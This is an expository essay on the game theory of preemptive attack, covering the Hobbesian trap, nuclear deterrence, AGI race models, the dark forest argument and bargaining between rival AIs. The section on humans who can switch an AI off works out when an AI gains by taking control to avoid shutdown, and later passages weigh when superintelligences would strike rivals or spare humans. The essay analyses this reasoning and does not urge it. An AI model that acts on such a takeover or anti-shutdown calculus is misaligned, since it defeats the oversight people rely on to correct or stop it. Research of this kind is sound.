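### How fear leads to attack

Two agents who both prefer peace can still attack each other if each fears that the other will strike first. This is called the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

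We can calculate how likely an agent must think an attack is before striking first becomes its better choice. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, and holding back while the rival strikes is worth 0. Striking a peaceful rival is worth s, and striking when the rival also strikes is worth m. If s is less than 1, neither side gains by striking a peaceful rival.

Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B will strike. If A holds back, it gets 1 when B is peaceful and 0 otherwise, so holding back has an expected utility of 1 − p. Striking has an expected utility of (1 − p)s + pm. Striking is therefore better when pm is greater than (1 − p)(1 − s), or equivalently when

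p > (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + m).

A loses 1 − s by striking a rival that would have stayed peaceful, and saves m by striking one that would have attacked.

| Situation | s | m | A strikes if B's chance of striking is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40% |
| Attacking a peaceful rival costs very little | 0.95 | 0.3 | 14% |
| Striking back at once saves very little | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80% |

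The assurance game described earlier, in which a surprise attack was worth 2500 and peace 3000, has a threshold of one third. If s is greater than 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and A strikes even if it isn't afraid of B.

How likely B is to strike depends in turn on how much it fears A. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side comes to fear the other's fear, even if both are rational and understand their situation.

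Extending the game above shows how this might happen. Suppose m is 0.3 and neither side knows the other's s, but both know it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.73 and 1.03. A tenth of such agents have an s above 1 and will strike no matter what. This 10% risk of attack makes agents with an s just below 1 strike too, which raises the risk to 21%. Some agents who would have accepted a 10% risk now strike as well, raising it to 37%, and the same process then raises it to 68% and finally 100%. Both sides strike, although nine out of ten such agents would have preferred peace.

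Fear doesn't always spread this far. If s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.19 and 1.09, a tenth of agents will still strike no matter what, but the risk settles at about 17%, because most of the others have too much to lose from a war. Being more intelligent wouldn't help an agent escape in the first case, because it would only reach the end of the same chain of reasoning sooner.

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, studied this kind of reasoning in a computer simulation. Their agents are civilisations, each with a level of technology that grows over time. On its turn, a civilisation can attack another, hide its own strength or do nothing, and an attack destroys any weaker target within range. A destroyed civilisation loses 1 point. Attacking also carries a penalty, which mostly represents moral reluctance.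 Each civilisation gets only noisy information about how strong the others are.

The simplest reasoners in the simulation expect everyone else to act at random. More sophisticated ones expect the others to be simple reasoners, so they consider what the others believe. Kuusela and Roy concluded that this higher-order reasoning makes the trap worse. Selfish civilisations always produced a warlike universe. Even civilisations that cared about others could attack first when they were unsure whether a growing neighbour would threaten them later.

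The simulation leaves out much of what might restrain an attacker. A stronger civilisation's attack arrives instantly and always succeeds, so a weaker victim can't retaliate. The reasoning also starts from an opponent that acts at random and might therefore attack, so there is something to fear from the beginning. Two superintelligences could know much more about each other than that.

Uncertainty makes agents in the simple Hobbesian game more aggressive, but it makes the AIs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's lag-attack-defence model more cautious. This is largely because those AIs can build a defence that stops every later attack, so an AI that fears attack builds one. In the Hobbesian game, an agent that fears attack can only strike or hold back and hope it isn't attacked.

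### Showing peaceful intentions

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that fear between states depends largely on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether others can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. The situation is most dangerous when attacking is easier and the preparations look alike, because even a state that arms only for its own safety will frighten its neighbours. AIs could easily be in that situation. An AI that searches its own software for flaws to fix also learns how to attack any rival that uses the same software.

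Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, replied to such pessimism in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997). He argued that states that only want security can often prove it by taking steps an aggressor would be unwilling to take. A state that never meant to invade anyone loses little by scrapping its invasion force, but an aggressor would be giving up its plans. In the starting case above, a gesture that lowered B's estimate of the danger from 50% to 20% would keep B from striking.

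This is harder for software. An invasion force is large and visible, and a state that scraps it needs years to build another. An AI's most dangerous weapon might be a list of flaws in its rival's systems, and no rival could be sure that the AI had deleted every copy. But an AI might be able to let a rival inspect its code, which no government can do with its leaders' minds.

Letting the other side see what you are doing may be very valuable. In *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, Schelling mentions a paradox that the physicist Leo Szilard had noticed. A country might want to give foreign spies immunity from prosecution, because they may be the only people who can convince the enemy that the country isn't preparing a surprise attack.

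### The ability to strike back

The same passage warns that being too good at surprise attacks can be dangerous, because an enemy that fears being disarmed may strike first. A country that wants to be safe should therefore care less about being able to destroy its enemy's weapons than about protecting its own, so that it can still retaliate after an attack. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability.

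Schelling points out in *The strategy of conflict* that this reasoning can reverse the usual advice about disarmament. Suppose a country needs 15 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively, and each missile fired at it has a 50% chance of destroying one of its own. If both sides have 20 missiles, an attacker that fires them all leaves its victim with about ten, which is too few. If both have 80, the victim is left with about 40, which is more than enough to retaliate. The larger arsenals are safer in this respect, although a war fought with them would be worse.

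In the Hobbesian game, a secure second strike raises the threshold for striking. Attacking a peaceful rival now brings retaliation, so s falls. A side that can still retaliate after being attacked also gains less by striking early, so m falls too. If s drops from 0.8 to 0.1 and m from 0.3 to 0.05, A strikes only if it thinks B is more than about 95% likely to strike. A backup alone doesn't give an AI a secure second strike, because something that can seriously hurt the attacker also has to survive.

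Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for the effect of retaliation. A first strike costs C and has a probability w of disarming the enemy. If it succeeds, the attacker wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D. Holding back preserves the peace, which counts as 0. The strike has an expected utility of wV − (1 − w)D − C, so it pays only if the prize is worth more than

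(C + (1 − w)D) / w.

If C is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile when the prize is worth more than about 12. The prize has to be worth more than 102 if the chance is 50%, and more than 910 if it is 10%. Retaliation is a stronger deterrent when it would do more damage and when the first strike is less likely to prevent it.

### Whether a race to AGI lacks this protection

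Tan argues that nothing similar would restrain a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do every kind of mental work that humans can. The players in this model are two countries or companies, and striking first means deploying an AGI first. Here w is the probability that the AGI is safe. If it is, the side that deployed it dominates the other completely. If it isn't, both sides suffer a catastrophe in which each loses D.

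The side that waits would suffer the catastrophe too, so D is the same whether a side leads or follows, and it cancels out when a side compares the two. Deploying first is therefore better than coming second whenever the prize is worth more than C / w. If C is 1 and w is 50%, the prize only has to exceed 2, whether D is 100 or a million. But if D is 100, deploying is worth more than 0 only if the prize exceeds 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region" because each side deploys there even though it expects to lose by it.

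The contrast with nuclear weapons comes partly from different assumptions about waiting. In the nuclear formula, a side that waits keeps the peace. In the AGI race, a side that waits sees the other deploy instead. Suppose there is only a probability q that the other side will deploy if this one waits, and otherwise nothing happens. Deploying first then pays if the prize is worth more than

(C + (1 − q)(1 − w)D) / w.

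If the other side is certain to deploy, D disappears from the formula, as Tan finds. If the other side is certain to hold back, the formula is the same as in the nuclear case. With the numbers above, even a 10% chance that it will hold back raises the threshold from 2 to 12, and a 50% chance raises it to 52. A bigger catastrophe therefore deters, unless each side is convinced that the other will deploy regardless.

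Tan defends that assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side should assume the other will accelerate. In a 2025 paper that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the choice before the race begins. They found that both sides can settle on restraint if the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. Which model fits better depends on whether either side can still persuade the other that it would stop.

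The claim that nobody could retaliate assumes that a safe AGI gives its owner complete dominance. A country with nuclear submarines could threaten to attack whoever deployed first. That threat would work much like the large financial penalty Tan proposes for deploying an unsafe AGI. Because the penalty falls only on the side that deploys, it doesn't cancel out, so it raises the threshold. The threat would fail if the new AGI could disable the submarines before anyone ordered a launch, or if nobody noticed the deployment in time. The losers of a race to AGI would therefore be unable to retaliate only if the winner could act faster than they could respond, which nobody has shown. The argument also doesn't apply directly to two superintelligences that already exist, since each might keep some weapons out of the other's reach.

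Tan identifies two more problems that could remain even if retaliation were possible. The first is that knowing more about a rival can sometimes increase the danger. A side that can see its rival is years from success has time to be careful, but a laggard that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize would reduce this pressure, and if that share were half, neither side would have any reason to hurry.

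A side may also want to go first because it trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. Deploying before the rival then reduces its expected loss by 10, so it would accept a loss of up to 10 to go first, even if the AGI were otherwise worth nothing to it. A superintelligence that thought its rival was more likely than itself to cause a catastrophe would have the same reason to strike first, and the more it cared about avoiding one, the stronger that reason would be.

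### When humans can switch the AI off

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI whose opponents are humans with an off switch. The AI gets one unit of reward in each period that it runs, and values each period 99% as much as the one before. Each period, there is a 1% chance that humans will shut it down for good. If it cooperates, its expected reward is about 50.25 units. If it takes control, it gives up the current period's reward but is safe from then on, which is worth 99 units minus any further losses from the takeover. So it should take control if those losses are less than 48.75 units. For an AI that values each period only 90% as much as the one before and faces a 10% risk of shutdown per period, the threshold is about 3.74 units.

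Humans who understood this wouldn't wait for the AI to act. Saklakov concludes that peace can be an equilibrium only if the AI would lose by taking over. Otherwise the humans do better by shutting it down first, and because the AI knows this, it has no reason to cooperate. The humans' fear also makes the problem worse. If fear raises the risk of shutdown from 1% to 10% per period, the patient AI should be willing to give up almost 90 units to take control, up from 48.75.

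Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If humans instead shut the AI down whenever an attempt fails, a patient AI that faces a 1% risk of shutdown while cooperating would need about a 51% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside. At a 10% risk, cooperating is worth so little to the AI that a chance of just over 9% would be enough. Humans are therefore safer if they can reliably defeat a takeover and rarely shut down an AI that is cooperating.

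## Whether a civilisation should destroy another it detects

Civilisations that live light years apart can't inspect each other's machines or hold a conversation, so they have few ways out of the Hobbesian trap. In *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, a character concludes that a civilisation should stay silent and destroy any other it finds. The case for destroying the other is the dark forest argument:

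1. Every civilisation puts its own survival first.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe is fixed.
3. No civilisation can verify another's intentions across light years.
4. A weak civilisation can become a strong one very quickly.
5. Therefore, a civilisation that detects another should destroy it at once.

Liu calls the problem with intentions a chain of suspicion. It can grow even between two peaceful sides, like the mutual fear that Schelling studied. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XVI* describes it as lasting until one side attacks. Two governments on Earth can try to end their suspicion by talking, but civilisations this far apart might wait centuries for a reply.

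Liu calls rapid growth a technological explosion. An observer 300 light years away who looked at Earth today would see the 1720s, when people had crude steam engines and no electric power. People now have nuclear weapons and spacecraft. A civilisation that ignores its neighbours because they look weak may therefore be misjudging how strong they have since become.

Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider a civilisation for which this problem would be extreme. It lives aboard ships so fast that 10,000 years pass outside for every year on board. A planet could go from its first farms to its first rockets in little more than a year of the travellers' time. The ships would also be vulnerable, because at that speed a one-gram pebble would hit them with the energy of about 200 megatons of TNT. Reiss and Feng think such travellers would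 have a strong motive to follow the dark forest strategy.

The dark forest argument applies to machines as well as to living things. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced civilisation we meet would probably be an AGI, and uses this argument as one of two reasons to think it would threaten our existence.

### Destroyer probes and the problem of translation

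Long before Liu's novel, Fred Saberhagen wrote stories about Berserkers, machines that roam the galaxy and destroy all life. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin took the idea seriously in *The Great Silence* (1983), a review of possible answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when they could have arisen in so many places. Brin pointed out that if someone released self-replicating destroyers just once, the machines could multiply across the galaxy and kill each new civilisation soon after it discovered radio. In *Xenology*, Brin adds that a civilisation might release such "deadly probes" by accident.

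Probes like these don't weigh the risks of an attack, so they are poor evidence about what a reasoning agent would do. It is also hard to explain why they haven't killed us, since Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that even slowly multiplying probes would very likely have reached Earth already. Evolution could produce a silent galaxy without any probes. According to MIT Technology Review's *Interstellar Predation Could Explain Fermi Paradox* (2011), if civilisations compete for scarce resources, the survivors may be the ones that happen to keep quiet.

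*A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) supports the premise about intentions with the view, from the philosophy of language, that words get their meaning from how speakers use them in a context. A linguist can learn an unknown word for "rabbit" by watching what people do and say when a rabbit runs past. A radio message from another star comes with no such context, and the two sides can't interact often enough to create one. If this is right, even a sincere offer of peace would be meaningless to its recipient.

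Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis compare first contact to the Cold War and argue that fear could push both sides towards the risk-dominant choice, which is the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold back. In the Hobbesian game described earlier, that choice is to strike, because striking first is better when the risk of attack is above 40%. However, they say it might be premature to conclude that humans should strike. They also think that spreading another civilisation's location would be very dangerous, because contacting it is fairly easy once people know where it is.

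A neighbour's past behaviour is also evidence of its intentions. If it could have attacked at any time in the last ten thousand years and didn't, that suggests restraint, even to an observer who can't understand its messages. But the observer would have to know that the neighbour could have attacked, and a peaceful civilisation can become hostile.

### What a strike could miss

In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) applies the history of nuclear deterrence to preventive strikes between stars. Korhonen concludes that an unprovoked strike would usually be a bad gamble, even if the two sides cannot prove their peaceful intentions.

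Korhonen doubts that competition for matter would cause many of these wars. A civilisation that can cross interstellar space must already be very good at recycling, and it could mine its own asteroids more easily than it could raid an inhabited planet. Recycling and local mining may not be enough if its needs keep growing. Growth of 1% a year would make them about 21,000 times larger after a thousand years. But Korhonen points out that we see no sign of anyone stripping whole star systems, so civilisations that grow like this may be absent from our galaxy.

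Fear is a more plausible motive, especially for a civilisation confined to one star system, because any fast interstellar probe is a potential weapon. A one-tonne probe at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 gigatons of TNT, about half of what Korhonen estimates for all the world's nuclear weapons. At 99% of the speed of light, it carries 131 gigatons. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs released roughly 100,000 gigatons, so an attacker that wanted to kill everyone would have to send much more than one small probe.

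The attacker would also be acting on old information. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. The attacker would see its victim as it was 200 years ago, and even a weapon travelling at almost the speed of light would take another 200 years to arrive. If the victim's strength doubled every 50 years, it would be 256 times stronger when the weapon arrived than it looked when the attacker decided to launch. With only 100,000 civilisations, the total delay would be almost 900 years rather than 400. A weak neighbour feared for its rapid growth would therefore be hard to destroy in time.

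Whether distance favours attack or defence depends partly on the weapon's speed. At half the speed of light, a weapon would take 400 years to cross 200 light years, and light from its launch would reach the victim 200 years before the weapon did. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would be only two years, but the attacker would need about 40 times as much energy per tonne. A forum post, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, suggests that basic physics gives the defender the advantage, but Korhonen expects that some attacks would always get through. No attack is certain to kill everyone, though, so a victim that can't protect its home planet may still be able to retaliate from somewhere else.

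Korhonen estimates that humans could have a permanent foothold in space within 100 to 200 years, well before a weapon launched from 200 light years away could arrive. A few survivors might be enough to rebuild. Five thousand people growing in number by 1% a year would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen gives about half that time, which would require 2% growth, but either is a short time for an attacker that wants permanent safety. The attacker could leave machines behind to hunt for survivors, but this would take far more resources.

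A civilisation might also misjudge the one it has detected. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees pleasure boats off a modern beach and concludes from their sails that nothing there threatens his war galleon. An advanced civilisation could even build primitive-looking decoys to find out who attacks them.

### The risk of striking and the risk of waiting

Korhonen combines these problems in one formula. An attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every important target, hits them all hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoids attack by anyone else. If it is 95% sure of each, and the four are independent, its chance of escaping is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% risk of punishment. If it is 90% sure of each, the risk is 34%. Korhonen suggests, from studies of nuclear strategy, that the threat of losing 1% to 10% of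 everything it has may be enough to deter an attacker, and an 18.5% risk of losing everything is worse than that.

The formula probably overstates the danger, because it counts every failure as leading to punishment. If survivors or witnesses punished the attacker in only a quarter of these cases, the 18.5% risk would fall below 5%. The attacker must also compare the risk of striking with the risk of waiting. An 18.5% risk of destruction would be worth accepting if the neighbour were otherwise 50% likely to destroy the attacker, but not if that likelihood were only 1%.

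Early in the Cold War, some American planners thought waiting was riskier than attacking. Korhonen recounts that in 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to seriously threaten the United States. Supporters of preventive war reasoned that if there is some chance of war every year, war will come eventually, and an early war would be less destructive than a late one. But war may never come if the yearly chance keeps falling. If it starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance that war ever happens is about 18%.

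Korhonen also argues that destroying a neighbour that can never harm the attacker doesn't make the attacker any safer, while a neighbour that can harm it may also be able to take revenge. The dark forest argument is strongest when the neighbour is harmless now but will be dangerous later. An attacker would have to detect the neighbour, decide to attack and strike during that period, and with a delay of 400 years or more it might easily be too late. A much older civilisation could avoid this problem by stationing weapons in every star system in advance, but it would then have little reason to wait until its victim had developed advanced technology, as humans already have.

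### Witnesses and hiding

An attack may provoke civilisations other than the victim. Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, argues that an attacker can't rule out that a more advanced civilisation is watching, and compares it to a hunter who shoots a child in the forest and draws other hunters to the sound. Yu therefore revises Liu's rule to say that a civilisation that discovers another should hide and reduce outside contact, because this is safer than attacking the other or even observing it.

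Witnesses could have this effect without a police force. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) discusses Torres's argument that nobody could create an interstellar government, and that a colonised galaxy would therefore probably fall into a war of all against all. Korhonen's witnesses would act for their own safety, because a civilisation that exterminates one neighbour might exterminate another. They would probably be relatives of the victim or the attacker, such as colonies of either species. The attacker's relatives might be the most dangerous to it, since they need the same kinds of places to live and could suffer in any retaliation. But each witness might hope that another would take the risk of punishing the attacker, or might decide that staying hidden was safer.

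In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, the economist Noah Smith doubts that hiding would work, because Liu seems to assume away very powerful telescopes. He also asks who would carry out the exterminations if everyone were busy hiding. A defender of Liu could answer that a civilisation might launch a small, fast projectile without building anything visible from far away. The telescope objection is harder to answer, because Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for around two billion years, so anyone with a good enough telescope could have suspected long ago that something lived here. Korhonen notes that if civilisations looked for living planets and destroyed possible future rivals, it would be difficult to explain why humans are still here.

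In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) see a crowded galaxy as a reason to hope that civilisations need not attack each other. Suppose civilisations are equally likely to be common or rare, and the chance of seeing one within 100 light years is 10% if they are common and one in a million if they are rare. Seeing one would then make it 100,000 times more likely that they are common than rare. If they are common, many others would have had a chance to attack both us and our neighbour, yet none has destroyed either. Jebari and Asker infer that some mechanism may be preventing attacks. If both sides expected that mechanism to keep working, neither would need to strike first.

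This argument doesn't require knowing why we and our neighbour have survived, but the reason matters a great deal. If attackers hold back because they fear witnesses, we may be safe. If nobody has noticed us yet, we could be in danger as soon as someone does. Our own survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because we couldn't ask the question if someone had already destroyed us. The neighbour's survival doesn't have that problem, although the neighbour may also have gone unnoticed.

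### Suppressing newcomers without fear

A civilisation could also prevent rivals from arising, without detecting or fearing them. The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues modelled this in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). In their model, loud civilisations expand in every direction at a constant speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and keep new civilisations from appearing there. Quiet ones do none of this and are hard to see.

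Hanson and colleagues observe that humans seem to have arrived early. If intelligent life depends on several very unlikely steps, it should become more common as planets have more time for those steps to occur, and most civilisations should appear long after ours. Expanding, or "loud", civilisations would explain our early arrival, because they will eventually fill the universe and prevent any new species from appearing. We don't see them because they expand so quickly that their light arrives only shortly before they do.

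The model has three parameters: how steeply the chance of a civilisation appearing rises with time, how often loud civilisations appear, and how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate these from the history of life on Earth, the date of our own arrival and the emptiness of the sky. Their results suggest that loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. These estimates depend heavily on a single example of intelligent life. If intelligent life took fewer unlikely steps to evolve than they think, or if our early arrival was luck, there may be far fewer loud civilisations.

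The expanding civilisations in this model outcompete rivals by using matter before anyone else can evolve from it, so they don't need the suspicion that drives the dark forest argument. Using a system's matter is also a better strategy for a destroyer probe than killing and moving on, because a probe that can sterilise a star system could probably settle there and build more probes. But we can learn little from the model about what two loud civilisations would do when they met. By then each would be spread over many galaxies, and neither could hope to eliminate the other with one surprise attack.

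### When agents nobody has seen might act

The arguments of Korhonen, Yu, and Jebari and Asker all rely on agents that the attacker hasn't detected. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) works out how much such agents could matter. Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike, ten of which assume that everyone who might act is known. Dam instead assumes an open roster, on which no agent can know that its list of the others is complete, however carefully it has searched.

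Dam calls the deciding agent V and the neighbour it has located U. V can strike U, collaborate with U, or do neither. Time consists of a first step and a number of later ones, and V wants to still exist at the start of as many steps as possible. Unseen agents may attack V, help V or strike U, and their actions may depend on V's choice.

Suppose V has worked out which of two courses is better if no unseen agent acts. Dam's rule gives the highest probability of such action at which V can still be sure of preferring that course, whatever else it believes. The rule uses four quantities:

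- **n** is the number of later steps, which must be at least two.
- **a** is V's chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks it and nobody helps it. It is less than 1 because V can also die of other causes.
- **m** is how many more steps V expects from the better course than from the other if no unseen agent acts.
- **w** is the probability V gives to an unseen agent acting.

The rule follows from how much unseen agents could harm V for choosing the course that looked better. Nobody attacks V in the first step, and anything done in a step takes effect at the start of the next. V is therefore certain to exist at the start of the first step, and exists at the start of the second with probability a, provided it hasn't observed that its course would destroy it. Unseen agents can only affect the n − 1 steps after that.

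In the worst case, they kill V as soon as they can if it takes the better course, and keep it safe if it takes the other. Even with their help, V's chance of reaching any later step is at most a, because it has to survive the first step without them. V can therefore lose almost a(n − 1) steps by taking the better course, but no more.

So V gains m if no unseen agent acts, which has a probability of 1 − w, and loses at most a(n − 1) if one does. The better course stays better as long as (1 − w)m is at least wa(n − 1), which is the same as

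w ≤ m / (m + a(n − 1)).

If w is above this limit, there is some belief about the unseen agents that would make the other course better.

Dam applies the rule to a neighbour, U, that V knows will attack it in each of the two later steps. V has a 90% chance of surviving a step in which it is not attacked, each attack by U has a 99% chance of killing V, and each strike by V has a 90% chance of killing U. If V does nothing, its probabilities of being alive at the start of the three steps are 1, 0.9 and about 0.01, which add up to 1.91. If it strikes, the last probability rises to about 0.73, because U will probably be dead before it can attack, and the total rises to 2.63. So m is 0.72, a(n − 1) is 0.9, and the limit is 0.72 / 1.62, or about 0.445.

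| Later steps | m | a(n − 1) | Limit on w | Limit if unseen agents never help V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

Even if U is certain to attack, V can't justify a strike by this calculation alone if it thinks there is an even chance that an unseen agent will act. The limit falls over long periods because V would probably die of something else before many steps had passed, so killing U can gain it only about seven steps, while a powerful helper might keep it alive for all two hundred. If V could rule out help, the limit would stay close to 0.47.

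Distance can also raise the limit. If V knew that an unseen agent's response could not arrive before the fifth of six later steps, its limit over those six steps would rise from 0.398 to 0.768. But V can't know this on an open roster, because it may have failed to detect a nearby agent.

Dam's result supports neither striking nor restraint. The same rule also limits the case for collaborating. With a neighbour that is sure to return V's collaboration, the limit for collaborating, rather than neither collaborating nor striking, is 0.459 over sixty later steps. Attracting attention can also help V. In one of Dam's examples, a strike reveals V to a weak attacker, which attacks V before a strong attacker that had been planning to do so. The strong attacker then expects to find less there and goes elsewhere. V can expect to still exist at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, but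 only 1.97 if it neither strikes nor collaborates.

The limit also allows for the worst belief V could hold, and a more definite belief may settle the matter. Suppose V thinks an unseen agent is 60% likely to act, but expects it only to attack, and to do so whatever V does. Striking the known attacker is then still at least as good as doing neither. To justify a strike when w is above the limit, V needs a view about how unseen agents would respond, unless it knows that every other course would destroy it. The dark forest argument, in the form above, includes no such view. If Jebari and Asker are right that one nearby civilisation implies many, w may well be high whenever a civilisation detects another nearby.

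Dam assumes that V cares only about how long it keeps the ability to make decisions. Dam's reason is that survival is the only aim we can safely attribute to agents that have survived. But an agent can survive for the sake of something else. The pi agent would give up some years for enough extra digits, and a civilisation with moral scruples might accept a shorter future to avoid killing billions. Neither could use the rule to decide how to make that trade.

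### Restraint towards civilisations never met

Even an agent that doesn't fear being caught might have reasons to spare a neighbour. One forum post, *Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI*, argues that an agent's best proof of trustworthiness is a long history of living beside others without destroying them. Destroying a neighbour would ruin that record, perhaps shortly before the agent met someone powerful. This gives an AI a reason to spare humans, but only if civilisations it met later could check its history. A superintelligence that could fake a convincing history would lose much less by killing them.

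In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way for agents to cooperate without meeting. If the universe is large enough, or there are many universes, there are probably distant agents who reason much as we do. Our decision is then evidence about theirs. Oesterheld concludes that we should give some weight to those agents' values, because if we do, they are more likely to give weight to ours.

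Suppose a strong civilisation would lose 1 unit of whatever it values by sparing a weak neighbour. Another strong civilisation, far beyond its reach, must decide whether to spare beings whose survival is worth 3 units to the first. If the first civilisation estimates that sparing its neighbour makes the other 40 percentage points more likely to spare those beings, its decision has an expected benefit of 1.2 units, which exceeds the loss of 1 unit. With a thousand such distant civilisations, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the probability that each spares such beings would be worth 3 units.

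The main objection is that the first civilisation's choice doesn't cause any of this. Whatever the distant civilisation does, the first one saves a unit by attacking. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects, therefore recommends attacking. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the outcomes one should expect given that one chose it, can recommend holding back. Philosophers still disagree about which is right. Even if the evidential view is correct, the civilisation would have to estimate how closely alien minds resemble its own, and a superintelligence with very unusual reasoning might find few others like it.

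Bostrom considered a different reason for restraint in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). The universe may already contain very powerful agents, such as advanced civilisations or beings running our world as a simulation, whose preferences or agreements create norms that newcomers ought to respect. Bostrom calls these agents the cosmic host and argues that we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that would be a good citizen among them. If their norms forbade destroying weaker civilisations, such a superintelligence would spare even a neighbour that could never retaliate.

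We don't know whether a host exists or what it would want. Its norms might protect newcomers, or they might let each established power suppress any rival that appears in its territory, as Hanson's loud civilisations do. A superintelligence might work out more about this than we can. But if it thought a host was as likely to punish mercy as killing, and just as severely, the possibility of a host would give it no reason to choose one over the other.

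## Bargaining or merging instead of fighting, and how bargains fail

An agent that can communicate with its rival can offer it a deal. Both sides should be interested, because a war would destroy some of what they are fighting over.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given what both sides lose in a war. Even if a state expects to gain from one, that doesn't explain why it and its opponent didn't agree beforehand on a division similar to the expected outcome and avoid those losses.

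### The range of deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs the two sides cA and cB. A's expected utility from fighting is p − cA, so it should prefer any larger share to a war. B's expected utility from fighting is 1 − p − cB. If A's share is x, B gets 1 − x, which is better for B than war as long as x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever A's share is between

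p − cA and p + cB.

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides would accept instead of war. If A has a 60% chance of winning everything and each side would lose 0.05 of the total value by fighting, the range for A's share runs from 0.55 to 0.65. At 0.60, each side gets 0.05 more than it could expect from a war. The width of the range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, whatever the odds. If A had a 90% chance of winning, the range would be just as wide, from 0.85 to 0.95.

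Fearon measures the damage from a war relative to the value of the prize. Two agents with little to gain from beating each other therefore have a wide range of deals they both prefer to war, even if a war would do little damage. An agent that can always use more resources values the prize highly, so the same damage matters less to it and the range is narrower.

The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the prize is divisible. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a deal can exist even without these assumptions. If A has a 60% chance of winning a war over a prize that can't be divided, the two sides can instead hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of getting it. Both then have the same odds as in a war, without the losses from fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.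 The difficulty is that the loser can still fight for the prize after the draw.

### Merging into a single successor

Scott Alexander described a more radical deal in *The Hour I First Believed*, a blog post that LessWrong quotes to explain the term "values handshake". In his example, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet, both know the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could agree to rewrite themselves as a single successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

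Alexander gives several reasons to prefer a deal to fighting. The loser of a war might be wiped out, and the winner might be too weak afterwards to resist a third party. A losing superintelligence might have some way to destroy the universe. If both sides can predict how the war would go, they don't need to fight it to find out.

The two AIs could also avoid war by splitting the universe, but a merger can make better use of it. Suppose there are 100 iron-rich stars, each of which can make three units of paperclips or one of thumbtacks, and 100 copper-rich stars for which the reverse is true. If each AI takes half of each kind, one makes 200 units of paperclips and the other makes 200 of thumbtacks. A merged AI could use all the iron-rich stars for paperclips and the rest for thumbtacks, making 300 of each. Two separate AIs could do as well by swapping stars, but they would have to trust each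 other to honour the swap, and they might also have to guard their border.

The successor's goal would need careful wording. If it valued each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4, and both took the same amount of matter, it would make only paperclips, and the thumbtack AI would have given up its existence for nothing. To get the 60–40 mix, the two AIs would have to specify the proportions, or make each extra paperclip worth less than the one before.

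Since such deals are possible, a war between rational agents needs an explanation. Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives three in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, building on Fearon's work. The agents may have private information, they may be unable to commit to a peaceful deal, or they may have made incompatible commitments. Clifton thinks that, apart from some implausible cases, only these could lead expected utility maximizers into a war that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. The list doesn't cover agents that lose nothing by fighting, such as one that values harming its rival as an end in itself.

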